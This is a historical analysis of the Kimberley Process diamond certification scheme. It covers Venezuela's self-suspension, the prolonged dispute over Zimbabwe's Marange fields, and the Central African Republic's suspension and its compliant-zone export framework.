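At the New Delhi Intersessional in June 2008, Venezuela announced that it was suspending itself for two years. IDEX Online's *Venezuela Withdraws, Cote d'Ivoire Wants In As KPCS Meet Closes* (2008) reports that Sanjay Kothari, chairman of India's diamond export council, called this "voluntary withdrawal" the most significant outcome of the meeting. The Plenary was expected to confirm the withdrawal later that year.

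The announcement suited almost everyone. Rapaport's *Venezuela’s Defection* reported a "collective sigh of relief" in the industry, which had avoided a complicated expulsion and the resulting bad publicity. The participants didn't have to find out whether they had consensus to expel Venezuela. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness thought the scheme would have done so if Venezuela had waited a little longer, but nothing in the previous three years suggests this was certain.

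Venezuela gave up little by suspending its legal diamond trade, because it had reported no exports for more than three years. It also avoided the label of an expelled country and the full readmission procedure that Congo had just gone through. Avi Paz, president of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, asked members of its 29 exchanges not to trade in Venezuelan diamonds, directly or indirectly, and any member who dealt in uncertified stones risked expulsion from their exchange. But smugglers were already disguising the stones as Guyanese, and a buyer in Antwerp would have struggled to recognise them.

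The Chair, by then Rahul Khullar of India, said that a team would visit Venezuela and report before the November Plenary. Yearsley asked how the scheme would put pressure on Venezuela to return, and who would monitor the diamonds that people were still digging up. A scheme whose members trade only with each other can threaten to cut a country off from that trade, but the threat has no force against a country that has already stopped trading. Some people in the industry privately suggested to Rapaport that certain Venezuelan officials were in no hurry to rejoin because proper controls would end profitable bribery. The magazine didn't name them, and the claim is hard to check, but it would help explain what happened next.

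### Eight years instead of two

The two years ran out in 2010, and Venezuela stayed outside the certified trade. In 2012 the Plenary in Washington gave it an ultimatum, which it failed to meet. The participants then had a clear case for removal and newly revised guidelines on serious non-compliance, but they chose to excuse Venezuela. The Kimberley Process' *Communiqué Final de la Plénière du Processus de Kimberley* (2013) acknowledged that unforeseen circumstances had prevented Venezuela from complying and recognised its current efforts, including setting up a national mining company. The review mission remained a condition of its full return.

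Venezuela probably sought to return in the end because it needed money. The government was in a deep economic crisis and wanted investment in its southern mining region. In May 2016, Khan, of the central bank, told Reuters that the country was certain to rejoin that year. That November the Plenary, meeting in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to readmit it. The Venezuelan government said the decision was unanimous, as Gupta (2016) reported in *Venezuela rejoins global anti-‘blood diamonds’ group*, and the World Diamond Council spoke of "the support of the full membership" in a statement carried by IDEX Online. Venezuela promised to start issuing export certificates again, though the scheme's figures show no exports in 2024 or 2025.

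The Kimberley Process' own records are unclear about when Venezuela returned. The current version of its *Venezuela* page lists a voluntary suspension from 2008 to 2016 but gives the date of entry as 2021, which would leave a five-year gap. An older copy of the page, with statistics up to 2020, gives the date of entry as 2003.

The 2021 date is almost certainly a mistake. According to National Jeweler, the Plenary that November admitted three countries, including Mozambique, and the Kimberley Process' *Qatar* page correctly gives the same year. Mozambique and Qatar attended as guests of the Chair because they weren't yet participants. The Kimberley Process communiqué doesn't list Venezuela among those guests, which is what one would expect if it had been back in the scheme since 2016. The current page also lists Venezuela as a continuous member of the working group on small-scale mining since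 2006. Someone probably entered the wrong year while updating the website.

### Why Congo returned sooner

Congo lost its legal trade against its will and rebuilt its controls in about three years, while Venezuela suspended itself on its own terms and stayed out for eight. Two cases can't establish that firm removal works better than negotiated self-suspension, even if these suggest it, because the countries differed in so many other ways. Congo might have reformed anyway as the region recovered from war, and Venezuela might have ignored an expulsion as it ignored the letters.

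Venezuela arguably had more to gain than Congo from a clean legal trade, so dependence on legal exports probably doesn't explain why the two cases differed. Congo declared $53.8 million of exports between April 2003 and May 2004, while Venezuela declared none after January 2005. But most of Congo's exports were other countries' diamonds, and compliance could never bring that business back. If Congo really mined 50,000 carats a year, exports of its own diamonds would have been worth about $4 million at the average price of $75.90 a carat. Venezuela's 150,000 carats would have been worth more than $11 million at the same price.

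Who would have received the money probably mattered more than the amount. Legal sales would have brought the Venezuelan treasury some tax, but miners and dealers were smuggling partly to avoid that tax, and any official who took bribes would have lost that income. The treasury's interest seems to have prevailed only when the country ran short of funds. In Congo, which had signed a peace agreement with its rebels as recently as March 2003, Akouala described readmission as good for business in general. For a government in that position, a reputation for laundering diamonds could cost far more than the diamonds were worth.

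Venezuela also cared somewhat about its reputation. It produced its overdue report when expulsion was on the agenda for the 2007 Plenary, and it suspended itself within days of the NGOs' demand in 2008. Both times it did just enough to remove the immediate threat, and neither step required anyone to change what was happening around Icabarú.

Congo also had a much easier task than Venezuela. Its main offence was certifying stones that it hadn't mined, and officials in Brazzaville could stop that without leaving their offices. Venezuela had to bring miners scattered across remote jungle, and the dealers who bought from them, into a legal system that they had good reasons to avoid. The Venezuelan government had handled the paperwork for about a year, so it could run an export office, but controlling the mines was harder, and it is doubtful whether any foreign penalty would have made it able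 to do so.

The Republic of Congo had powerful opponents within the scheme because its trade drew diamonds out of the DRC and Angola, both participants. Venezuela's smuggling did no comparable damage to an African producer, and Angola acted as its go-between. Some participants argued that Venezuela deserved gentler treatment because its diamonds were unlikely to be funding a war. Ian Smillie of Partnership Africa Canada replied that nobody excused Russia or Canada from the rules on that ground.

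The treatment of Ghana in the same period suggests that the link to conflict mattered a lot. Investigators suspected that Ghana was exporting stones from rebel-held parts of Côte d'Ivoire. In the first half of 2007, while Venezuela was refusing to allow even one visit, the scheme sent several missions to Ghana, and foreign experts examined all of its diamond exports. They found no conflict diamonds. However, Ghana had cooperated, so the difference in scrutiny might reflect its willingness to admit inspectors as much as the scheme's priorities.

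Neither case is much evidence of how the Kimberley Process would treat a large producer. Congo's declared exports were worth well under 1% of the $8.6 billion of rough diamonds that participants reported mining in 2003, and excluding it gave the DRC a better chance of selling its own stones legally. Venezuela's output was smaller still by weight. The other participants could therefore act, or decline to act, without worrying about their own supply or creating a large parallel trade.

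The two cases would have given a government with something to hide good reason to keep inspectors out. Congo let the review mission in and was removed within five weeks on the evidence of the mission's report. Venezuela refused to admit inspectors, and for three years the participants had only an NGO's investigation and their own unanswered letters.

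## Zimbabwe's Marange fields and the failure to agree, 2008–2011

Zimbabwe admitted a review mission in 2009, as the Republic of Congo had five years earlier, and the inspectors again found serious breaches. Congo was out of the scheme within five weeks, but Zimbabwe stayed in while the participants argued for two years about a single diamond field, Marange, near the border with Mozambique. Much more was at stake than in Congo or Venezuela. Marange was producing about six million carats a year by 2010, according to International Crisis Group's *Time to Rethink the Kimberley Process* (2010), compared with perhaps 50,000 for the whole of Congo.

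### The army seizes the fields

The rush began in 2006, when African Consolidated Resources, a British-registered company with exploration rights, reported finding diamonds and asked the government to help control villagers who had started digging. According to *The Marange Diamond Fields of Zimbabwe* (2011), the government declared the fields open to everyone instead and soon stopped the company from working there. Within months, 15,000 to 20,000 people were digging without licences. The police arrested about 9,000 people in Marange in a crackdown that began in November, but the digging continued.

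The scheme's inspectors missed the problem at first. A review mission flew over Marange in 2007, concluded that little mining was taking place there, and judged Zimbabwe's controls satisfactory overall. By October 2008 more than 35,000 people were mining or buying diamonds in the area.

On 27 October 2008 the government launched a military operation called Hakudzokwi, or "No Return", with more than 800 soldiers. Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* found that the army killed more than 200 people as it took over the fields, then tortured villagers and forced adults and children to dig. Human Rights Watch (2009) said its researchers had made two trips to Zimbabwe in February 2009 and interviewed more than 100 people, including witnesses and miners. The death toll is the organisation's own, and later accounts mostly repeat it. But the Kimberley Process mission that visited a few months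 later corroborated the violence, describing "unacceptable and horrific violence against civilians by authorities".

Human Rights Watch thought the operation was meant both to restore some order and to give army units a share of the diamonds when the state was nearly bankrupt. The army rotated units through Marange roughly every two months. In Human Rights Watch's view, the rotation kept senior officers loyal to ZANU-PF, the party of President Robert Mugabe. Since February 2009, ZANU-PF had shared power with its main opponent, the Movement for Democratic Change (MDC), but kept control of the security forces.

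### Which rules Zimbabwe had broken

The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as those that fund rebels. In Marange government soldiers were doing the killing, so the diamonds mined there fell outside the definition. The International Crisis Group concluded that the scheme had no legal basis for banning Zimbabwe's exports and might not be able to expel the country.

That conclusion seems too strong. Participants must also meet the minimum requirements, and Congo had lost its place for breaching those alone.

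There was a good case that Zimbabwe had failed to meet those requirements. The review mission that visited from 30 June to 4 July 2009 saw soldiers involved in smuggling, according to Voice of America's *Zimbabwe's Marange Diamonds Put Kimberley Process to the Test*. Much of the contraband went to Mozambique, which was outside the scheme. The changes Zimbabwe later agreed to make suggest what the other faults were. It had to create a paper trail for diamonds that the police seized, tighten security where officials stored and processed stones, and reconcile its production and sales records for 2007 to 2009 to establish what had happened to its stockpiles. A government with such gaps in its security and records can't honestly certify where its exports come from.

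JCK pointed out that participants had singled out Zimbabwe because of the violence, and that many other African producers had smuggling and corruption too. Poor record-keeping therefore doesn't explain why Marange got so much attention. The dispute was harder to settle because Zimbabwe could put up fences, install cameras and claim to have met the requirements, while its critics were still asking about the soldiers.

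### Swakopmund, November 2009

The review mission recommended suspending Zimbabwe's diamond imports and exports for six months, as Bizcommunity's *Zim* (2009) reported. The Canadian Chair had acted against Congo between meetings. But in 2009 the Chair was Namibia, an ally of Zimbabwe, and the question was left to the Plenary, which met four months later in Swakopmund, Namibia, from 2 to 5 November.

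Before the meeting, governments considered a full suspension, a partial suspension covering only Marange, and asking Zimbabwe to suspend itself, as Venezuela had done the year before. NGOs wanted the whole country suspended. According to sources quoted in JCK's *Kimberley Process Decision on Zimbabwe Stirs Controversy*, neighbouring countries blocked a full suspension. Zimbabwe could have blocked it alone, but didn't have to because its allies were willing to object. Negotiators then spent seven hours on a compromise.

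The Kimberley Process issued an *Administrative Decision* on 5 November 2009, with a Joint Work Plan attached. The Plenary found "credible indications of significant non-compliance", and Zimbabwe acknowledged "certain challenges". From that day, a Kimberley Process Monitor, chosen jointly by the scheme and the Zimbabwean government, had to examine and certify every shipment from Marange before export. The Monitor was to have "unhindered access" and visit the relevant sites at least monthly.

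Some of the plan's other provisions had firm dates. An independent forensic audit of the stockpiles was due by 1 March 2010, and mining companies were to finish their security systems by December. But the plan set no final date for the army's withdrawal. Soldiers were to leave in phases "as investors take occupation and implement security on site", so their departure depended on how quickly Zimbabwe found companies to replace them.

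Global Witness objected that the plan did not mention the army's role in mining and smuggling, or past abuses. The plan mentioned soldiers only to call for their withdrawal, and gave no reason for it. Partnership Africa Canada (2010) regretted that the Plenary had not taken up its proposal for independent monitoring of all participants. The restriction did not cover Zimbabwe's two other diamond mines, Murowa and River Ranch. The scheme had never before restricted only one region of a country.

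### How the work plan moved the veto

Until 5 November, Zimbabwe certified its own diamonds, and stopping the exports required consensus, so one objection from Namibia or from Zimbabwe itself could keep the trade legal. After that date, the default was no export, because no Marange stone could lawfully leave without the Monitor's certificate. The restriction had no expiry date, so lifting it required a new decision, which either the United States or Canada could block alone.

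Zimbabwe had agreed to this, probably because suspension was then a serious possibility and the plan at least offered a route back to legal sales. Mugabe's government may also have expected its allies to win the argument at the next meeting. By June 2010 they had won over most of the participants, but a majority was not enough under the new default.

The decision was unclear about who could end the restriction. On a plain reading, the Monitor could certify shipments one at a time, and the two meetings in 2010 were only to "review" progress. In practice, the participants acted as if they had to approve a return to exports together. Zimbabwe therefore had some grounds for feeling cheated when the Monitor declared himself satisfied and exports were still blocked.

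### Tel Aviv and the supervised sales of 2010

The scheme chose Abbey Chikane, the South African who had led the mission to Congo, as Monitor. He first visited from 1 to 3 March 2010, JCK reported, and returned in late May. By then two joint ventures, Mbada and Canadile, were mining inside fenced areas. Each was half-owned by a subsidiary of the state mining company.

On 25 May Chikane met confidentially with Farai Maguwu, the head of a local research group that monitored abuses in Marange. Nine days later the authorities arrested Maguwu and accused him of giving the Monitor false information. The arrest gave other witnesses good reason to keep quiet, and Chikane lost much of his credibility with the NGOs because of it.

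In June Chikane reported that Zimbabwe had met the minimum requirements. According to Kabemba's *The Kimberley Process and the Chiadzwa Diamonds in Zimbabwe* (2010), Chikane recommended that the country be allowed to sell the stones Mbada and Canadile had mined since November 2009, but hold back older ones until the auditor reported. The same month, Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos* found that killings had abated but that the armed forces still controlled most of the fields. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side admitted, because Chikane was clearing the output of two fenced mines, while Global Witness estimated that the army held some 90% of the area.

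The participants met in Tel Aviv from 21 to 23 June and talked through the last night. Most African governments, India, China and Russia wanted to accept Chikane's recommendation. The United States, Canada and Australia refused, with some support from the European Union. Exports required agreement, so the few objectors prevailed. The civil society coalition, which had arrived demanding full suspension, called the deadlock the "least bad" outcome, according to Global Witness. Zimbabwe threatened to export without approval. It had also threatened to leave the scheme if others "demonised" it, in Kabemba's paraphrase.

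A compromise followed in July at a World Diamond Council meeting in St Petersburg. Zimbabwe could hold two supervised sales of Marange diamonds, and a review team would visit to decide whether full exports could resume. Maguwu was out of jail on 12 July, though prosecutors didn't drop the charges until October. The International Crisis Group credited the breakthrough to the MDC, which had joined ZANU-PF in urging Western governments to give way because the country badly needed the revenue. That request was harder to dismiss coming from a party whose supporters ZANU-PF had attacked during the 2008 election.

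At the first auction, on 11 August, Zimbabwe sold 900,000 carats for an estimated $46 million, of which the government received $30 million. An Indian company, Surat Diamond Sourcing, bought 83% of the stones. Zimbabwe sold at least another 400,000 carats at the second auction, in September. Rapaport, the diamond trading network, had told its members to boycott the sales and threatened to expel any who took part, but there were plenty of other buyers.

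The sales hurt the opponents' position. The opponents could still veto legal exports, but everyone had now seen that buyers in India would take large quantities of Marange stones as soon as the paperwork was in order. Zimbabwe had also learned that it could win concessions without removing the army from most of the field.

### Jerusalem and the violence clause

The review team visited Marange in August, around the time of the first auction, and came back divided. Nearly all participants nonetheless accepted that Mbada and Canadile should be able to export, but they disagreed about what safeguards should apply afterwards, especially about how to stop the exports again.

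On the last day of the Jerusalem Plenary in November 2010, the United States accepted wording that would have let exports resume. Canada, Australia and the European Union blocked it, according to sources quoted in JCK's *Kimberley Process Plenary Again Ends in Stalemate*. Some governments apparently felt that others had gone too far in negotiating on their own. Zimbabwe's mines minister, Obert Mpofu, announced that his country had official approval anyway and would begin exporting at once. The Chair, Boaz Hirsch of Israel, repeatedly denied that there was an agreement and said that the 2009 work plan still bound Zimbabwe.

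The negotiations moved to the Working Group on Monitoring, the committee that follows up compliance problems. Its chairman was Stéphane Chardon of the European Union, who had handled Congo's readmission. The group met in Brussels before the end of the year, without Zimbabwe, and agreed on a draft that would let the two mines export. The draft also included a procedure for stopping further exports if violence returned, which participants called the "violence clause". The United States championed the clause, but Zimbabwe complained that it made stopping exports too easy.

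Once full exports resumed, they would again continue by default. Any government that wanted to halt them after a new massacre would need consensus, which Zimbabwe or Namibia could block. The violence clause would have given critics a way around such a block, so both sides were bargaining over who would hold the veto in the next crisis.

Hirsch declared the draft ratified on 18 January 2011 because no objection had arrived in the allotted period. His successor as Chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, reversed this on 4 February, citing the objection from Namibia that nobody else recalled. If Namibia did object, it kept the diamonds of its ally Zimbabwe off the legal market, because the restriction was still the default. Objecting would make sense only if Zimbabwe preferred further delay to the violence clause. Zimbabwe may have felt able to wait if it was smuggling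 the stones out anyway, as JCK reported that many people had begun to suspect.

### The Chair acts alone

On 19 March 2011 Yamba, citing "a lack of consensus", himself authorised Mbada and Canadile to export their current production and their stockpiles, apart from stones dating from 2007 to 2009. His notice included a draft decision with a weaker clause on violence. If the working group still couldn't agree on that draft at its next meeting, he wrote, "exports shall continue until the Administrative Decision is passed".

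That sentence would have changed the default back in Zimbabwe's favour. The country could have exported for as long as the dispute lasted, and its allies could have blocked the consensus its critics needed to stop the exports.

Yamba had a partial precedent in the removal of Congo, which the Chair had also announced without a decision of the Plenary. But almost everyone supported that removal, while Yamba was overriding objections that governments had been making for nine months. The core document provides only for consultations when consensus fails. His critics also cited an administrative decision of November 2010, which stated that the Chair "represents the collective will of the participants".

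Chardon told participants that there was "no consensus" and that Marange diamonds needed further consultations before anyone could trade them. The United States said it would treat the stones as non-compliant and threatened measures against buyers, but the African Diamond Producers Association urged everyone to accept the Chair's decision. De Beers advised its customers to "exercise caution".

Each importing government now had to decide whether to accept the Kimberley Process certificates that Zimbabwe was issuing. South Africa accepted at least one parcel. David Kassel, a director of Mbada, told Voice of America that the company had sold "very small parcels" to South African customers and would continue to do so. According to the diamond analyst Chaim Even-Zohar, no other country had publicly said it would allow such imports, but he warned that dealers could mix the stones with others and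 send them on under valid certificates, and that few customs officers would notice.

In April the working group tried again in Dubai, once more without Zimbabwe. Its members dropped the violence clause and made it harder for a human rights complaint to trigger an investigation. JCK described the new text as fairly close to what Yamba had wanted. Zimbabwe didn't reply for some time, then rejected the text and insisted that it was already free to sell. The Chair had given it permission to sell without conditions, so it had little reason to accept even light ones.

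### Kinshasa, June 2011

By the time of the Intersessional in Kinshasa, JCK had counted at least six failed attempts to settle the matter. Elly Harrowell of Global Witness thought Zimbabwe was deliberately wearing the others down. Harrowell told Voice of America that its government "waits until everybody's fed up with talking about it" and then gets away with a light deal.

Zimbabwe and its allies now wanted a weaker text than the Dubai one, which would have no violence clause and would drop the local NGO "focal point". The scheme had created that post after the doubts about Chikane's work, and Shamiso Mtisi held it, but Mpofu had refused him access to Marange. From the information he could gather, Mtisi reported that police and soldiers routinely drove illegal diggers off the fields before official visitors arrived, often with violence. They had done so before a visit by the African producers'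 association in April. If he was right, delegations were seeing Marange at its calmest, and their visits were causing some of the beatings.

The United States, Canada and the European Union objected to the text, but most other participants endorsed it. On 23 June Yamba issued a notice allowing exports, "effective immediately", from Mbada and from Marange Resources, the state company that had replaced Canadile. JCK reported that he described it as a "compromise document". The State Department replied the next day that the text "did not attract consensus" and that exports should not proceed. Human Rights Watch (2011) urged governments and companies to ignore Yamba's decision.

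The NGO coalition walked out at the end of the meeting and declared "a vote of no confidence". It particularly objected that the text did not protect Zimbabwean groups that reported on the fields. This was a practical worry after what had happened to Maguwu, because the scheme depended on such groups for most of its information about Marange between official visits.

### Zimbabwe's case

After the June notice, Mpofu told Reuters, "We want to be treated like any other country" (reprinted in the Los Angeles Times, *Zimbabwe diamond export ban ends, despite objections*). His government had a case, since no rebel group was selling Marange diamonds and many participants agreed that the scheme should not police what a state did inside its own borders. The scheme's Monitor had also found two mines compliant. Other producers had smugglers and corrupt officials too, but the scheme did not send a monitor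 to certify each of their shipments.

Zimbabwe also claimed that the real motive was political. The United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union, which blocked its exports, had also imposed travel bans and asset freezes on its leaders. Voice of America reported that Washington saw the diamond money as strengthening ZANU-PF's side of the coalition government. The scheme's minimum requirements don't cover who receives the money from legal exports, so to the extent that this was Washington's reason, Zimbabwe was right that its opponents were applying a rule the scheme didn't have.

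But suspicion of Western motives doesn't answer the evidence of non-compliance. The scheme's own inspectors had recommended suspending Zimbabwe. On sovereignty, Zimbabwe had itself accepted the work plan, and Alan Martin of Partnership Africa Canada said that the scheme only had to get Zimbabwe "to do what it agreed to as a sovereign nation". Ian Smillie, who had helped design the scheme, argued that a participant needs good internal controls and credible penalties for smuggling, and that Zimbabwe had neither because officials, soldiers and police were themselves smuggling.

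The argument that Zimbabwe had met the technical requirements is stronger for the two mines than for Marange as a whole. Even JCK's reporter, who was unsympathetic to Zimbabwe's position, wrote that the violence inside the fences was widely said to have stopped. Outside the fences, soldiers were still running the digging, and without reliable production figures, stones dug there could have entered the mines' stocks and been exported with a certificate. The opponents therefore had good reason to insist on monitoring, but less reason to keep the two mines shut while they argued.

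Researchers who wanted better government in Zimbabwe disagreed about exclusion too. Claude Kabemba thought trade inside the scheme would ensure at least a minimum of transparency, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Politics, Principles and Practice* (2011). Others wanted Marange stones classed as conflict diamonds because the money from them helped keep a violent party in power.

### The settlement of November 2011

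The Plenary reached agreement in Kinshasa on 1 November 2011. The British minister Bellingham (2011) summarised the terms for Parliament. Zimbabwe could export from the Marange sites that already met the scheme's standards, and from other sites once independent experts had approved them. Civil society would have a role in monitoring. Zimbabwe agreed to bring all of Marange into compliance. If it had not done so by the next Plenary, participants would have to discuss whether to renew the agreement or take other measures.

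Bellingham's list of safeguards contains no procedure for stopping exports if violence returned. The opponents had already conceded the violence clause at Dubai in April, and they seem to have given it up permanently. They kept some control over new mines, because an unapproved site stayed closed until the experts cleared it. Approved mines could again export by default, at least until the participants took the matter up at the next Plenary.

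The opponents' veto had been losing its effect for months. They could keep Marange exports formally unauthorised, but they couldn't make South Africa reject a parcel, and every accepted parcel made the next one easier to sell. Bellingham gave Parliament a similar reason for settling, saying that without any agreement, diamonds from non-compliant mines might reach international markets as well.

The choice of the next Chair may have helped. In June the scheme had no Vice-Chair in line to succeed Yamba, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which were on opposite sides of the Zimbabwe dispute, both wanted the post. *Kimberley Process Clears Zimbabwe Diamonds for Export; US Chairmanship Mooted* (Nyaira and Gonda, 2011) cited sources who said that the United States might become deputy chair under the new deal. The United States got the chairmanship for 2012, with South Africa to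 follow in 2013, according to a World Diamond Council statement carried by The Retail Jeweler (2011). Nobody confirmed that the chairmanship was traded for the Zimbabwe agreement, but both were settled at the same meeting, and an American Chair could at least watch how Zimbabwe carried out the agreement.

The Plenary appointed Chikane and the Belgian-based diamond expert Mark Van Bockstael as its Monitoring Team. The team worked fast. On 17 November it approved Anjin, a joint venture with a little-known Chinese company. It then spent two days in December and part of January inspecting the Diamond Mining Corporation, whose foreign partner came from Dubai. *Compliance Verification Report* (Chikane and Van Bockstael, 2012) declared that company's mine "fully KPCS compliant" as of 16 January.

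Their report gives a good idea of what compliance had come to mean. It describes fences, cameras, a vault, and a workforce of about 455 that included 300 security guards. The company had sorted its entire output since August, almost 428,000 carats, to build a profile of its typical diamonds that officials could compare with later parcels. The inspectors worried that the company was struggling to keep its fence secure after heavy rain. They also found that 21 of the 114 families due to be resettled from the concession had moved. Controls like these make it much harder to slip outside stones into a mine's exports, and the inspectors in 2009 would have welcomed them, but officials could learn little from them about what soldiers were doing elsewhere in Marange.

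Zimbabwe reported exporting 7.2 million carats from all its mines in 2011. The Ministry of Mines and Mining Development's *Zimbabwe 2011 Annual Report to Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* listed 148 export certificates, 64 of them for shipments to the United Arab Emirates and 32 for South Africa. The figures don't separate Marange from the other mines or show how much was exported before the November agreement. The ministry still complained that sanctions by some participants were holding up Zimbabwe's trade.

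### The boycott and Global Witness's departure

The NGO coalition was absent when the participants settled. It had announced in October that it would boycott the Kinshasa Plenary because Yamba had approved Zimbabwe's exports without consensus. Yamba answered that the meeting would go ahead and that he would "continue to work with those who wish so".

The coalition called the settlement "a pure business deal" (Naidoo, 2011, *NGOs slam KP decision on Zimbabwe diamond sales*) and warned that diamond money could pay for political violence before Zimbabwe's next election. Chardon took a more favourable view, arguing that the scheme had shown it could take on a new kind of problem and bring about real improvements on the ground. Even Zimbabwe's harshest critics acknowledged that conditions had improved since 2008. It is harder to say how much the scheme contributed, because the government had its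 own reasons for replacing thousands of illegal diggers with companies in which it held a half share.

Global Witness had warned in June that it was becoming difficult for civil society groups to justify taking part. In December 2011 it left the scheme it had helped create. The rest of the coalition stayed on as an observer, still without the power to object.

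## The Central African Republic's suspension, 2013–2024

Kimberley Process participants suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, about two months after rebels seized its capital. No government objected, whereas two years of argument over Marange had never produced a full suspension of Zimbabwe. The participants took eleven years to lift the Central African Republic's suspension completely.

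### Rebels take over the government

In March 2013 Seleka, a coalition of armed groups, captured the capital, Bangui, and overthrew President François Bozizé. Its leader, Michel Djotodia, replaced him. Controls on the diamond trade collapsed and rebels held active mining areas, according to *Kimberley Process may ban diamond exports from Central African Republic*. The Kimberley Process Chair, Welile Nhlapo of South Africa, told reporters that the scheme would review a possible suspension on 10 May.

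Some Seleka commanders went into the diamond business themselves. *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task* (Beevor, 2024), a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), describes a commander known as General Nama who took over a diamond buying house in the south-west. He reportedly forced miners to sell to him at a fraction of their stones' value and charged others heavily for permits to dig.

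The traditional definition of conflict diamonds covers only rebels, and Seleka was now the government, whether or not anyone considered it legitimate. JCK nevertheless reported that the country's stones met the definition because a rebel group was leading the violence. That was true only in spirit, but the case was still much closer to the definition than Marange had been.

The same problem had arisen during the country's suspension in 2003, after Bozizé himself seized power with fighters who had exploited diamonds on the way to Bangui. Beevor explains that the fighters' stones stopped counting as conflict diamonds once he was president. The scheme reinstated the country after two months, after he assured it that he would keep conflict diamonds out of the country's exports.

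During Bozizé's last years in power, other armed groups were mining diamonds in the north-east while fighting his government. Those diamonds fitted the definition of conflict diamonds almost word for word. Bozizé denied there was a problem, and the country kept exporting diamonds from every region without restriction. The literal case for suspension was therefore, if anything, stronger before the 2013 coup than after it, so the definition can't fully explain the timing of the suspension.

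The decision they took in May 2013 didn't depend on the definition. AWDC's *Kimberley Process Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic (Temporary Suspension)* gives two grounds for it. The country could not then fulfil the minimum requirements, and conditions there made extra checks unfeasible. The Republic of Congo had lost its place on similar grounds.

### Agreement in five weeks

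On 18 April 2013 Nhlapo issued a notice calling for enhanced vigilance. The suspension followed on 23 May and halted all the country's imports and exports of rough diamonds. The participants adopted it by written procedure, so they didn't have to wait for their June meeting in South Africa.

The Kimberley Process letter names 19 supporters of the suspension. They include the United States, Canada and the European Union, which had held out against Zimbabwe, and South Africa, India and Russia, which had been on the other side. Ukraine also supported it, as did Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two African producers that might have been expected to resist a precedent for suspending one of their own.

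Few participants had a reason to object to the suspension. The country's legal diamond trade was small, so the main buyers did not depend on it, and other producers would not be hurt by losing a competitor. Zimbabwe had been able to count on Namibia's support, but Djotodia's government was two months old and had no comparable defender. The industry also wanted the suspension. Eli Izhakoff, the president of the World Diamond Council, called it "tough but appropriate".

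The new authorities in Bangui could apparently have blocked the decision with one letter of objection. JCK reported that Nhlapo had received no objections, so they must not have sent one, even though the country had a great deal to lose. Diamonds had made up nearly 40% of the value of its official exports before the crisis, according to Rough&Polished's *Failed embargo, new crises* (2025). Djotodia's ministers may have hoped that cooperation would bring quick readmission, as it had for Bozizé, and later that year the government presented a work plan for restoring its controls. Alternatively, a ministry in a looted city may have been unable to answer a letter from the Chair in time.

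The suspension still had to pass into national law. AWDC's *European Commission Regulation regarding CAR temporary suspension* (2013) dates the EU's regulation to 25 June, a month after the decision.

Djotodia lost control of his fighters, and a transitional government replaced him in January 2014. The remnants of Seleka retreated north, while the anti-balaka militias, which had formed to fight them, held territory elsewhere. Both sides taxed mines or the roads leading to them. At their June 2014 meeting in Shanghai, the participants heard that mining was continuing and that some international shipments had contained the country's diamonds.

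The Kimberley Process responded with its *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014), under which importing countries were to seize the country's diamonds and photograph suspicious parcels. The scheme's diamond experts would compare the photographs with a "footprint", a profile of the sizes and qualities that the country's mines normally produce. The country's government could export small quantities for research into how to recognise its diamonds. Customs officers had to pick out stones that smugglers had mixed with others, which is hard even with a good profile.

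### How a district could reopen

By 2015 the transitional government had regained enough of the south-west for the participants to consider allowing some exports. A review mission visited in May. At their June meeting in Luanda, Angola, the participants agreed in principle that exports could resume from districts that passed certain tests. The Kimberley Process's *Administrative Decision on Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* (2015) amended the suspension of 23 May 2013 rather than ending it, so diamonds from all other districts remained barred from export unless the participants agreed otherwise.

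An annex, Kimberley Process' *Operational Framework for Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds*, set out how a sous-préfecture, or administrative district, could become a "compliant zone". It had to meet four tests:

- The government had sufficient control, through its local administration, mining officials, police and anti-fraud unit.
- There was no evidence of systematic activity by rebels or other armed groups that affected controls on diamonds.
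- The security situation let people and goods move freely.
- The government had put the required monitoring in place.

A national Follow-Up Committee of officials, local industry and local civil society first assessed the district. It sent its reasons to a Monitoring Team drawn from the scheme's governments, industry and NGOs. If the team disagreed, the committee could submit more evidence, but the district stayed closed until both bodies were satisfied. Either body could close it again on its own.

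The framework therefore provided a way to stop exports again, which the Marange settlement lacked. Opening or closing a district didn't require every participant's consent, so the government in Bangui couldn't protect a district's exports by objecting at a Plenary.

Each parcel had to carry evidence of where it came from. Regional mining officials registered special sales slips for stones from compliant zones and took digital photographs of every diamond. Anti-fraud officers then escorted the stones to Bangui in tamper-resistant bags, along with the original documents. Buying houses had to keep full records and store stones from different places separately. Each month the Monitoring Team examined the paperwork and compared the stones' photographs, sizes and qualities with what the district normally produced. The scheme also included plans to use satellite images and geological surveys to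 estimate how much each zone could be mining, so that a sudden surplus would stand out.

A gap in the framework let buying houses purchase stones from districts that had not qualified, as long as they stockpiled them instead of exporting them. The stockpiling requirement kept those stones out of certified trade, but money could still reach areas where armed groups might be taxing the miners.

The reopening was slow. In September 2015 the whole country was still suspended (AWDC, *CAR still suspended by Kimberley Process*, 2015) because the government had not yet carried out the framework and the review mission's report was unfinished. Faustin-Archange Touadéra took office as elected president in March 2016. That month the new Chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, arranged a meeting at which the mines minister and the country's largest diamond company agreed to the framework,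 according to JCK's *The compliant zones must have procedures to ensure traceability*.

Bin Sulayem announced the first compliant zone, Berberati in the south-west, in a notice dated 14 April 2016 (Diamond World, 2016). On 2 June he told participants that the Monitoring Team had cleared the first parcel, of 3,702.89 carats (Kimberley Process, 2016). Nearly a third of its weight was "carbon", presumably carbonado, a black diamond with industrial uses. Boda, Carnot and Nola followed later in 2016. By 2019 there were eight compliant zones, all in the south-west.

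The eight zones make up a third of the country's 24 diamond-mining areas, but western districts had always produced most of the stones. Rough&Polished, summarising research by the Belgian institute IPIS, put the zones' historical share at 65–75% of supply by volume. By that estimate, the scheme had formally reopened most of the trade within three years of the first shipment.

Little of the trade came back, since smuggling remained easier and cheaper. The Monitoring Team had to approve every shipment in advance, which probably contributed. Its members were volunteers scattered around the world, so exports could leave in only one week of each month, according to the World Diamond Council's *KP Plenary Agrees to Provisionally Restructure System*. Traders complained that the delays made it hard to finance their purchases.

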